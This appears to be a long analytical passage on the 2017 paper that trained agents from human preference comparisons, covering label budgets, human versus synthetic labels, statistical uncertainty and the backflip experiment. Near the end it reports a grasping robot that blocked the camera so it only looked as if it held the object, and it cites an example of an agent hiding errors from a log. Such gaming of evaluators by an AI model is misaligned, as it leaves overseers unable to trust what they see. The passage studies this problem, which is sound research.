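Christiano and colleagues measured success on the robot tasks by the average true reward an agent collected. With 700 synthetic labels, their agents could "nearly match" ordinary training on all eight tasks when results were averaged over five runs. Learning was less stable and varied more between runs than with ordinary training. They also plot results for 350 labels but don't discuss them in the text.

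With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which surprised the researchers. The program derives every label from the true reward, so the labels can't add any information to it. The advantage must come from how the predictor turns the labels back into rewards, or from some other difference in training.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped". Shaping means giving credit for steps on the way to a goal. For example, when a robot crouches and then jumps forward, the true reward comes mainly from moving forward, so the crouch earns little. But the program judges each 1.5-second clip as a whole, and clips that contain a crouch tend to win because they often contain the jump as well. The predictor therefore learns to give the crouch a positive reward, and the agent gets credit for it right away instead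 of having to work out that it led to the jump.

Christiano and colleagues offer two more mundane explanations in the conference version of the paper. First, they rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1, while the true rewards had whatever scale the task's designers had chosen. Second, they added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for randomness in the agent's actions, when agents learned from the predictor. They did this because an agent whose reward keeps changing needs to keep exploring. The bonus was 0.01 on every task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001.

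If better shaping produced the gain, learning from comparisons has an advantage over learning from the true reward. If the entropy bonus or the scale produced it, ordinary training might have done equally well with the same adjustments. None of the ablations varied the entropy bonus or the scale, so the experiments don't show which explanation is right. The safer result is that agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary training on every task.

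That result also depends on how simple the robot rewards were. In all eight tasks, the true reward is at most a quadratic function of quantities such as distances, positions and velocities. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for these tasks. They used a neural network so that the same method could handle goals without a simple formula, such as the backflip. The 700 labels were enough to learn these rewards, but a more complicated goal could need more.

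### The Atari games

An Atari predictor takes four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, as input, and it has to learn to recognize ships, balls and blocks before it can evaluate what happens to them. This harder task is probably one reason the Atari budgets were so much larger.

The table gives the results for each game, averaged over three runs. The scores are round numbers from the later table by Ibarz and colleagues, which almost certainly reports the synthetic runs. For scale, the fourth column gives the average score of an expert game tester whose play Ibarz and colleagues used as demonstrations. The last column gives the 2017 paper's assessment.

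| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Expert tester | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,204 | matches or comes close, even with 3,300 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | −8 | matches or comes close, even with 3,300 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 74,374 | gets near, but learns more slowly |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 89,210 | gets near, but learns more slowly |
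| Space Invaders | not given | not given | not given | never matches; often passes the first level |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 38 | never matches; reaches 50 "with enough labels" |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 641 | hard for both |

Pong is the clearest success. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the agent's score of 20 means it typically won by about 21 to 1. BeamRider gained nothing from the additional 2,200 labels. In both games, 3,300 labels was the smallest budget the evidence supports, so fewer might also have worked.

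Christiano and colleagues don't say how many synthetic labels they used when they came close to ordinary training on Qbert and Seaquest. On Qbert, the score with 5,500 labels was 2.6 times the score with 3,300, so the two can't both be close to the score from ordinary training. Their judgment that synthetic labels came close is therefore probably based on 5,500 labels or more. The same is likely true for Seaquest, where the larger budget raised the score by half.

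On Seaquest, however, the algorithm learned little even from the true reward, and it learned about as much from labels. A score of 1,200 is less than 2% of the expert tester's average. The 2017 experiments were designed to test how much performance an agent loses when comparisons replace the score, so a small loss doesn't mean the agent plays well.

A Breakout agent that scores 20 has clearly learned something, and Christiano and colleagues describe the improvement on Breakout and Space Invaders as substantial. But in DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout" the system "failed to work at all". They didn't separate results from human and synthetic labels, and the failure on Qbert happened with human labels. For Breakout, their description is closer to the truth if the goal is to replace the game score as the training signal. Ibarz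 and colleagues list a score of 310 for an agent trained on the true reward, although that agent used a different algorithm and also learned from the expert's demonstrations.

Enduro is a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent acting at random rarely passes one, so even ordinary training has trouble getting started. The program that supplied the synthetic labels picked whichever clip had the higher reward, so the agent got no credit for only catching up with the car ahead. Its score stayed at 0 with both label budgets. People did give credit for catching up, and the agent trained on their labels did much better.

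### What changed the result at a fixed budget

The ablations show which parts of the method the agents needed to learn from so few labels. As with the main results, the researchers present most outcomes as curves and discuss only some of them.

Results depended heavily on when the labels were collected. When the researchers collected them all before training began, the predictor learned only part of the true reward, and the agent pursued that part at the expense of the rest. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

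The likely reason is that the early clips showed almost no won points, because an untrained Pong agent misses the ball constantly. From labels on those clips, the predictor can learn that missing the ball is bad, but it has little evidence that getting it past the opponent is good. Under such a reward, an endless rally would score about as high as any play could. Labels collected later would include some won points and correct the mistake. If this variant also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, the predictor would have had even less to learn from, since 2,000 of its 5,000 labels would have been dropped before the agent started to learn.

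The researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of 1.5-second clips on the robot tasks, but couldn't do so on Atari, where the predictor needs several consecutive screens. Performance on the robot tasks differed greatly, and they concluded that matching the clip results with single frames would have taken "significantly more comparisons." With 700 comparisons, single frames cover 1,400 moments of behavior, while clips cover 21,000 to 84,000. A program answered these comparisons, so the test doesn't measure how much harder it would be for a person to judge a robot's speed from a still image.

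The variant that learned from exact totals did worse on the robot tasks, probably because training penalized the square of the predictor's error on each clip's total. A 10% error on a clip with a total of 100 adds 100 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a clip with a total of 1 adds only 1. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on clips with large totals and does little to capture the small differences among the others. With comparisons, a pair that the predictor already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, however large the totals are.

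Clipping the rewards to between −1 and 1 avoided this problem on Atari, although comparisons and totals still gave significantly different results on individual games. The researchers couldn't use clipping on the robot tasks because the agent needs to know how large one reward is relative to another. So on those tasks, comparisons were easier to learn from, even though each one carries less information than an exact total.

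Another variant removed the penalty on large network weights and kept only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorizing. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss how this variant performed, saying only that the penalty had helped in early experiments.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The full method draws candidate pairs of clips from the agent's latest behavior. Each of the three predictors gives a probability that the first clip will be preferred, and the method keeps the pairs on which the predictors disagree most, measured by the variance of the three probabilities.

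| Candidate pair | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.00007 |

In this invented example, the method would choose pair A. The predictors trained on different samples of the same labels, so when they disagree, those labels probably don't yet show which clip is better. All three are confident about pair C, so a label would most likely confirm their prediction. They also agree that the clips in pair B are about equally good. A rule that looked for probabilities near one half would waste a label on B, because more comparisons won't reveal a better clip when the two are equally good.

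Choosing questions this way seems a sensible way to save labels, but random choice did better on some tasks, which Christiano and colleagues attribute only to the crudeness of their method. They would have preferred to ask the questions with the highest expected value of information, meaning those whose answers are expected to improve the result most.

Disagreement among the predictors can differ from the value of a label for several reasons. Three predictors are very few for estimating uncertainty, and they can all make the same mistake about behavior that no label covers, in which case they agree and the method doesn't select that behavior for labeling. They can also disagree strongly about strange behavior that a good agent would never show, so labels go to comparisons that don't matter for the task. If the method picks many pairs before the predictors update, the pairs may all concern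 the same question, which one or two labels would have settled. A random sample avoids this repetition and matches what the agent actually does. The 2017 experiments didn't test these possible mechanisms separately. With only three to five runs per curve and unstable learning, chance could also account for some of the differences.

The variant with a single predictor also had to choose its pairs at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one predictor. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having three. A fair test of averaging three predictors would compare it with the variant that kept all three and chose pairs at random, but Christiano and colleagues don't discuss that comparison.

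Later researchers have disagreed about whether the technique is worth using. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did no better than random choice and slowed predictor updates. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used it in every experiment, citing Lee and colleagues' earlier comparison of selection methods, in which it had reliably produced the best policies.

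The number of pairs available to choose from may explain part of the conflict. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a simulated maze test in which six people each answered 100 queries and the program trained on 15 of the answers. Choosing those 15 at random worked slightly better than choosing them by disagreement when the pool was one person's answers, but slightly worse when it was all 600. The paper's explanation is that picking informative queries matters more when there are more to pick from.

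On that reading, choosing pairs by disagreement had little chance to help in the 2017 experiments, which drew ten candidates for each pair they kept. The maze test had about seven answers for each one used in its single-person pools, and 40 in its pooled data if the program again used 15, so the 2017 ratio is closer to that of the single-person pools. However, the differences in the maze test were small, and its agent learned from a fixed set of recorded behavior instead of producing new behavior as it trained.

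## How did runs with real human labels differ from runs with synthetic labels?

Christiano and colleagues found that, on the robot tasks, human labels generally ranged from half as effective as synthetic labels to equally effective, though they did better than synthetic labels on Ant. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human labels did better on Enduro, but on Qbert the agent trained with them never got past the first level.

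Both rates match the ratio between two budgets the researchers had run, 350 and 700 on the robot tasks and 3,300 and 5,500 on Atari. The rates are coarse because the researchers could only see which synthetic curve a human curve more closely resembled.

At those rates, a person would need about 1,400 comparisons, or 70 to 117 minutes, to match 700 synthetic labels on the least efficient robot task. Matching 5,500 synthetic labels on Atari would take about 9,200 comparisons, or 8 to 13 hours. The researchers never collected that many human labels for one run, so these estimates assume that the rates hold with more labels.

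The 40% figure is also hard to establish on several games. In the scores that Ibarz and colleagues later reprinted, BeamRider, Pong, Breakout and Enduro each have the same score at 3,300 labels as at 5,500, so a human run that reached that score would match both budgets. Of the table's six games, only Seaquest and Qbert have different scores at the two budgets, and the human run on Qbert failed. The original researchers may also have compared how fast the agents learned, but they don't explain how they got the figure.

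### What people judged

The program that produced the synthetic labels compared the true reward in the two clips. People instead followed written instructions, reprinted in an appendix, that only partly matched the true reward.

| Task | What the researchers asked people to prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | The robot's center moving right, with height as the tiebreaker |
| Swimmer, Cheetah | Moving right as fast as possible |
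| Ant | Standing upright, or failing that a high center, with speed to the right as the tiebreaker |
| Reacher | The arm's marker staying close to the target |
| Double pendulum | Both poles pointing up and the cart near the middle |
| BeamRider, Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships (good) and not getting shot (very bad) |
| Enduro | Passing cars and not getting passed |
| Qbert | Changing the color of blocks (good) and not falling off or hitting enemies (very bad) |

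For Reacher, the researchers also told labelers that being near the target for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance. Suppose one arm is on the target for half the clip and 2 units away for the other half, while a second arm stays 1 unit away throughout. If the true reward falls in proportion to distance, the totals are equal and the program records a tie. If it falls with the square of the distance, the first arm's average penalty is 2 and the second's is 1, so the program picks the second, which agrees with the instruction. Christiano and colleagues write that most of the robot rewards are linear, but they don't give the formula for each task, so the instruction may have matched the true reward or differed from it slightly.

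People and programs also call ties in different situations. Two robot clips almost never earn the same true reward, so the program nearly always picks a winner, even when nobody could see the difference. People answered "tie" when the clips looked about the same, and the researchers told them to expect many ties on the single pendulum once it had fallen over. On Atari, the program often calls a tie when a person may still see that one agent is playing better.

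Some of the Atari instructions made human labels more like the synthetic ones. Labelers had to ignore how many lives an agent had left or which level it had reached, and judge only what happened in the clip. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. But the instructions called dying "very bad" without giving it a number, so each labeler had to decide how many enemy ships would make up for one death. The program that produced the synthetic labels applied a fixed penalty when a game ended.

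The researchers measured every run by the game's score. If people's labels taught an agent to avoid getting shot, and it hit fewer ships as a result, it would score lower despite doing what the labelers wanted. Some of the gap between runs with human and synthetic labels could therefore come from labelers valuing something other than the score, rather than from bad judgment.

### Ant, Enduro and Qbert

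On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels "significantly outperformed" synthetic ones on the task's true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to prefer an upright robot. If one clip shows the robot sliding quickly to the right on its back and another shows it standing still on its feet, a person following the instructions has to pick the second. The program that produces synthetic labels might pick the first, because the true reward combines speed with a bonus for staying upright, and enough speed can outweigh the bonus. A robot that has learned to stay on its feet is then in a good position to learn to walk.

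That idea came from the researchers' instructions, and the contractors only applied it. A program that followed the same rule might have done just as well, but Christiano and colleagues don't report trying one. So the Ant result is evidence that the rule in the instructions was a better training signal than the true reward, and weaker evidence that people notice things a program can't.

Enduro is a better example of people adding something. The instructions mentioned only passing cars and getting passed, but labelers also tended to reward an agent for closing in on the car ahead, which the program never did. The agent trained on their labels beat ordinary training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of DQN, another algorithm, which learns to estimate the long-term value of each possible action. Ordinary training has trouble getting started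 on Enduro, so luck may have contributed to a single good run, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the agents trained on synthetic labels scored 0.

On Qbert, the agent trained on 5,500 human labels failed to beat the first level, while the agent trained on 5,500 synthetic labels scored about 13,000 on average. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, their instruction to Atari labelers to use "can't tell" as little as possible may have made things worse, because training discards "can't tell" responses but treats guesses as real preferences. The researchers report neither how often people answered "can't tell" on Qbert nor any test with longer clips, so their explanation remains untested.

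### Why human labels might be worth less

In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues give three possible reasons why human labels did somewhat worse than synthetic labels on most games: people made mistakes, contractors labeling the same run were inconsistent with one another, and contractors worked at an uneven pace. There is little evidence for any of these reasons, and the conference version omits the sentence that lists them.

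For mistakes, they report no error rate. The 10% of random answers that they assumed would mean a wrong answer 5% of the time. A rough calculation shows that errors on this scale could matter. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a comparison that is always right carries one bit of information. With an error rate $p$, it carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 5% errors that is 0.71 bits, at 8% it is 0.60, and at 11% it is 0.50. By this measure, 8% of answers being wrong would be enough to make a human label worth 40% less than a synthetic one, and 11% would halve its value. Real learning doesn't follow this formula exactly, because the two answers are seldom equally likely and some mistakes do more damage than others. Still, the gap doesn't require careless labelers.

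Contractors may have judged Atari clips inconsistently with one another because the instructions let each person decide how to weigh good and bad events. The robot instructions left less room for disagreement, since most of them named a single goal or ranked the criteria. On Hopper and Walker, though, two people could still disagree about when two robots were "roughly tied" on the main criterion. Measuring this disagreement would have required having several people label the same pairs, which Christiano and colleagues don't report doing.

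The only direct evidence that an uneven labeling pace affected training is the irregular Hopper curve, which the researchers attribute to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They worry that labels arriving in bursts cover too narrow a range of situations. Between bursts, the policy also keeps training on a predictor that gets no new labels.

The Hopper curve for human labels is weak evidence, however, because it shows a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs, which smooths out the wobbles in each. Christiano and colleagues also report that training on learned rewards was generally less stable than ordinary training, so a single run with synthetic labels might look irregular too.

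Comparisons between human and synthetic labels are also complicated by timing, because labels arrived on different schedules in the two kinds of run. Releasing synthetic labels at the exact times the human labels arrived would remove this difference, and any remaining gap would be due to judgment. The 2017 experiments did not include this control.

### One human run per task

Each curve for human labels comes from a single run. On Atari, each point averages the reward over about 150,000 consecutive frames, which measures that one agent's performance more precisely but doesn't show how another agent trained the same way from a different random seed would have done.

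An author labeled Reacher and Cheetah because of time constraints, so only six of the eight robot tasks tested whether contractors could teach the agent. This probably matters little on Cheetah, where the instruction is to go right fast. On Reacher, the labeler has to weigh distances over a whole clip, and someone who knows the algorithm and the task may do that better than a contractor.

Suppose each run on a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, so the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $p^n$. The lowest $p$ for which this chance is at least 5% is $0.05^{1/n}$, the 95% lower bound. One successful run establishes little about $p$, because the bound for $n = 1$ is only 5%.

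| Successes | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

A single success with human labels could therefore come from a method that fails 19 times out of 20 on that task. Likewise, after one failed run on Qbert, the true success rate could still be as high as 95%.

Christiano and colleagues report no failures with human labels on the eight robot tasks, which together are better evidence than any one task. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, eight successes out of eight would put the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate at 69%. But the researchers chose standard benchmark tasks, and the pooled figure can't show whether a particular task, such as Hopper, works reliably with 700 labels.

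The exchange rates have the same problem. Suppose the scores on a task vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between one human run and the average of three synthetic runs then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, or about $1.15s$, so the two would have to differ by about $2.3s$ to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging five synthetic runs lowers this threshold only to about $2.1s$, and even an unlimited number would leave it at about $2s$, because most of the uncertainty comes from the single human run.

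### How much do repeated runs differ?

Experiments with the same algorithm, TRPO, and some of the same robots show how large that run-to-run variation can be. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, which the 2017 paper calls Cheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average curves looked like the results of two different algorithms. A t-test comparing the groups gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. With ten runs, a t of that size would normally give a p of around 0.00002. Henderson and colleagues describe the result as an average over all of training, so they probably averaged t and p separately.

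The variation depends heavily on the robot. Henderson and colleagues also estimated 95% confidence intervals for TRPO's average score on four of the robots used in 2017. The last column below roughly estimates the uncertainty for a single run, which is $\sqrt 5$ times the uncertainty for an average of five runs.

| Robot | Average score | 95% interval | Half-width of interval | Rough equivalent for one run |
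|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,965 | 2,854 to 3,076 | 4% | 8% |
| Walker | 3,072 | 2,957 to 3,183 | 4% | 8% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,254.5 | 999 to 1,464 | 19% | 41% |
| Swimmer | 214 | 141 to 287 | 34% | 76% |

These agents learned from the true reward on the standard tasks. Training on a learned reward varied more, so the 2017 runs with human labels were probably less predictable than theirs. On Swimmer, a run with human labels could fall well below the synthetic average by chance alone. A large gap on Hopper or Walker would more likely reflect a real difference.

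Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) report a similar false difference in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five HalfCheetah runs, although both sets used the same algorithm. Small samples can also miss real differences. In their second example, which compared two different algorithms, five runs of each had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the one they had observed, and ten runs of each reduced that chance to 19%. They recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot study to estimate the variation.

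Averages can also hide failures. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two algorithms, including PPO, a successor to TRPO, 100 times on each of 59 robot tasks. The distribution of scores was often lopsided or had two peaks, and 30% of the PPO runs failed on a task of swinging up a pendulum. At that failure rate, a single run has a 70% chance of succeeding, and three runs have a 34% chance of all succeeding. From one run, we can't tell whether the Qbert failure was one of a minority of bad runs or the normal outcome for human labels on that game.

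Researchers disagree about how many runs are enough. Henderson and colleagues declined to name a number. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which about 20 runs captured the variation and 30 gave an accurate average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that a stable median score across the games needed roughly 50 to 100 runs. They considered this too much computation for most projects, and recommended reporting a range of plausible values and averaging the middle half of the scores, which needs fewer runs. Their agents trained for only 100,000 steps, so the number may not apply to runs of 50 million steps.

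Comparing agents on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether they learned a game, takes especially many runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compared agents with and without a memory network, needed 93 runs to detect a 10-point difference in the percentage of runs that learned a task, and 369 to detect a 5-point difference.

Other evidence is more favorable to small samples. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, and on most tasks further runs brought little improvement. But on two tasks, three runs happened to give very similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. By this standard, the five synthetic runs per robot task were a reasonable minimum and the three per game were risky. A confidence interval can't be calculated from a single human run.

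More human runs would have been affordable. Matching the number of synthetic runs would have taken four more human runs on each robot task and two more on each game, or 99,400 more comparisons. At 3 to 5 seconds each, that is 83 to 138 hours of labeling, which would cost about $600 to $1,000 at the US minimum wage. The researchers were probably limited more by time than by money, since an author had to label two of the tasks for lack of time.

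## How much feedback did the backflip and the other unscored behaviors need?

Agents don't need human comparisons to learn a task that already has a score, so Christiano and colleagues also taught them three behaviors that had no suitable built-in score. The one-legged Hopper learned to do backflips, the Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg, and an agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers used the same settings as in the earlier experiments and gave all the feedback themselves.

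| Behavior | Comparisons | Human time reported | Comparisons before any learning | Agent's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip | 900 | under an hour | 225 | about 70 simulated hours |
| Cheetah on one leg | 800 | under an hour | 200 | not stated |
| Enduro, level with other cars | about 1,300 | not stated | 500 | 4 million frames |

The figures in the fourth column depend on the assumption that "the same parameters" included the opening batches of the scored tasks. The Enduro agent got less than a quarter of the usual amount of feedback for Atari.

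The Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode", but changes in the background confused it. Fewer than 900 answers can be enough for a backflip, since *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a double backflip from 300 human answers.

Finishing 900 comparisons in under an hour means averaging less than 4 seconds each, which is within the 3 to 5 seconds that contractors took. At that pace, the Enduro budget would take 65 to 108 minutes, so the abstract's "about an hour" is at the low end for that behavior. The backflip doesn't fit the statement by Leike and colleagues that 30 minutes of feedback "from a non-expert" could teach it. Finishing in 30 minutes would have required an answer every 2 seconds about clips lasting 1.5 seconds, and the person answering was one of the researchers.

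The contractors' instructions include an "even mode" for Enduro, so the researchers at least prepared to have contractors label that task. In this mode, labelers were supposed to penalize both passing and getting passed, but having no cars around was also fine. An agent could therefore satisfy a labeler by driving alone. Christiano and colleagues don't report a run with contractors in this mode.

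### How much of the behavior did people see?

The clips from the backflip run totaled 45 minutes, about 1.1% of the robot's practice time, which is close to the "less than 1%" claimed for the scored tasks. The Cheetah's 800 pairs of clips totaled 40 minutes, which would be less than 1% only if the robot practiced for more than 67 hours.

The backflip figure assumes that the clips played at real speed, which may be wrong. Gymnasium's current documentation for the simulated robot, *Hopper*, lists a default step of 0.008 seconds, so 1.5 seconds of movement would take about 188 steps. Christiano and colleagues reported robot clips of only 15 to 60 steps. Either their Hopper took longer steps or the clips played in slow motion. If they played in slow motion, 900 pairs of 60-step clips would contain 108,000 of the roughly 31.5 million steps in 70 hours, or 0.3%.

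For Enduro, the share was up to 1.6% if the 4 million "frames" are agent steps, or up to 6.5% if they are raw game frames. The lower figure seems more likely given the speed of training. The ordinary Atari runs covered about 580 agent steps per second. At that speed, an Enduro run of 1 million agent steps would have taken 29 minutes, and the labeler would have had to answer one comparison every 2.2 seconds to finish the 800 left after the opening batch. A run of 4 million agent steps would have taken almost two hours, leaving 8.6 seconds per answer. The higher figure is still possible if training ran more slowly or paused for the labeler.

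### What are 900 bits of feedback?

OpenAI described the backflip as needing "900 bits of feedback". A choice between two clips carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand. When the likelier answer has probability $q$, the average information is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

| Probability of the likelier answer | Bits per answer | Total for 900 answers |
|---|---|---|
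| 50% | 1.00 | 900 |
| 73% | 0.84 | 757 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 422 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 73 |

The 900 two-way answers could carry at most 900 bits, and they probably carried fewer. If 5% of the answers were wrong, even perfectly balanced questions would yield only about 640 bits.

OpenAI was almost certainly counting answers, not measuring information in bits. The labeler had four possible answers, so each answer would carry two bits if all four were equally likely.

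Nine hundred bits is about 112 bytes, the size of a short sentence of plain text. That is surprisingly little for teaching a backflip, but the feedback only had to convey the goal. The agent learned the movements through 70 hours of practice. The predictor's input was also fairly simple, with 11 numbers for the Hopper's position and motion and 3 for its action, whereas an Atari predictor gets raw screens. Even so, with these inputs, a network of the size Christiano and colleagues describe has about 5,200 parameters, nearly six per comparison. The labels alone can't determine that many parameters, which is one reason the method needs safeguards against memorizing the labels.

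The form of the question also affects how much can be learned from each answer. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, taught a Hopper to backflip by having people rate, from 1 to 5, how closely its movements resembled a video of a backflip. When they collected 400 ratings of a Hopper acting at random, many were 1s, since random movement looks nothing like a backflip. Ratings that are nearly always 1 provide little information, but comparisons can still be useful at this stage because one robot may tip backward a bit more than the other as it falls. The first 225 comparisons in the 2017 backflip run would all have been of random movement.

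### The hand-written alternative

In the preprint's introduction, Christiano and colleagues say it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the new behaviors. But OpenAI's announcement, which Christiano co-wrote, includes a hand-engineered reward function for the backflip that took two hours to write. The robot trained on it did a backflip, though OpenAI called it "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

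The formula is short. Write $b$ for how fast the torso rotates backward, $h$ for its height, $s$ for its backward speed, and $p$ for the sum of each joint's torque times its rotation speed, a measure of how hard the joints are driving the movement. The reward at each step is

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)$$

The robot earns reward for rotating backward and loses it for rotating forward. The terms in parentheses raise the reward when the robot is high up, pushing hard or drifting backward.

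Suppose the torso rotates backward at 5 radians per second, with $p$ and $s$ both zero. At a height of 1.75 meters, the reward is 7.6. A robot rolling along the ground at a height of 0.3 meters would earn 5.5, which is still over 70% as much. The formula also has no term for landing upright, although the robot has to land well enough to jump again to keep flipping. A person comparing clips can prefer a clean landing without having to write a term for it.

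The comparison of two hours with less than one is fair in some respects, since the same laboratory used both methods to teach the same robot the same trick. But OpenAI gives no measure of elegance, and the people who judged it had developed the winning method. OpenAI also doesn't report how many attempts each method took, whether the two hours included test runs, or whether another hour of work would have improved the formula. The labeling time leaves out the work of building the system. Later users had less of that work to do after OpenAI released the code, which OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes as less than 1,000 lines of Python, excluding the learning agents.

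A written formula can be reused without more human feedback. In 2023, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* trained a Hopper to backflip on synthetic labels. It replaced the human judge with the 2017 formula, which OpenAI had presented as the worse option.

Writing the formula can also be quicker now that a language model can draft it, but someone still has to check that it rewards the right behavior. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes reward code that a language model wrote for a Hopper backflip. The code rewards the foot joint's rotation speed in either direction and heavily penalizes moving backward, so nothing in it favors a backflip over a front flip.

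A later experiment with a drone shows more clearly how far a hand-written reward can be from what a person wants. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) compared a person's choices on 1,000 pairs of maneuvers with the rankings from a hand-written reward. Excluding the 76 pairs that the person called ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A policy trained on the person's choices still performed the loop, both in simulation and on the real drone. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to the formula, not careless labeling. The 2017 researchers could have run the same check by applying their formula to the 900 pairs they had judged, but they don't report doing so.

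### Evidence from videos

The only evidence for the three new behaviors is a set of videos, a sentence or two of description and a count of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues don't mention a judge from outside the team, give a success rate or say how many runs they tried. The paper's three conference reviewers didn't ask about the success rate or the number of runs.

The total feedback needed depends on the number of attempts. If training succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. A team that made five attempts and published the best video would have used 4,500 comparisons, although the published run used only 900. There is no evidence that this happened in the paper. But the documentation for *rl-teacher*, the code that OpenAI released, includes a Hopper backflip and the note "All videos are cherry-picked". It doesn't give the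 number of discarded runs either.

The backflip and the other unscored behaviors could have been measured. The simulator records the angle of the Hopper's torso, so a program could count complete turns and upright landings. It could also measure how far the Cheetah traveled with one leg off the ground, or how often the Enduro agent passed a car. These measurements would be poor training signals because an agent could exploit them, but they would work well for checking an agent that had never trained on them.

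The videos show that training with 900 comparisons can produce a backflip, but they don't show how often it will, or whether a contractor who had read only a sentence of instructions could get the same result.

### When the labeler can't see the mistake

A second problem with judging from video is that a behavior can look successful when it isn't, which affects training as well as evaluation. In the same announcement, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected solutions found by AI systems, people were watching from a single viewpoint. OpenAI doesn't say how many comparisons this robot received.

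More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped. Suppose a real grasp and a fake one look identical on screen, and a labeler prefers either to a miss 95% of the time. Under the softmax formula, leaving aside the allowance for mistakes, the predictor learns that both are worth about 2.9 more than a miss, since $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. A hundred thousand comparisons would estimate that difference more precisely than a hundred would, but the real and fake grasps would still be worth the same. The agent then settles on the fake grasp, because blocking the camera's view is easier to learn than picking something up.

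*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. If evaluators see only part of what happens, and the same events always look the same to them, training on their preferences selects the policy that looks best to them, even if another policy does the task better. In one example, an agent runs commands on a user's computer and the evaluator sees only a log of the output, so the agent can look better by keeping errors out of the log.

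OpenAI solved the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people judge depth. This made each comparison more informative and did not rely on collecting more of them. The backflip didn't need such a fix because the Hopper robot moves in a single plane, so a camera at its side shows everything a labeler has to judge.

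## What happened when outsiders re-implemented the method?

People outside OpenAI and DeepMind have got the method to work on only a few tasks, and they seldom report how many comparisons it took. The fullest account is Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Rahtz wrote the re-implementation mentioned earlier, in which labeling took about 7 seconds per comparison.

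### Rahtz's three tasks

Rahtz started with a task he designed himself, moving a dot to the middle of a square, and then tried Pong. A program answered the comparisons for both. He used human labels only in Enduro, to teach an agent to stay alongside other cars. Christiano and colleagues had taught the same behavior without a score, but changes in the background had confused their agent. Rahtz avoided that problem with a time limit that kept the weather from changing.

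The Enduro run took about two and a half hours. The labeler spent the first hour on 500 comparisons of an agent acting at random, the same initial number as in 2017. The predictor then trained on those answers for half an hour, and the policy trained for the last hour while the labeler kept answering. Rahtz doesn't give the total number of comparisons, but at the same pace an uninterrupted final hour would add another 500, making about 1,000. The 2017 figure of about 1,300 therefore looks realistic, at least for this slightly easier version of the task.

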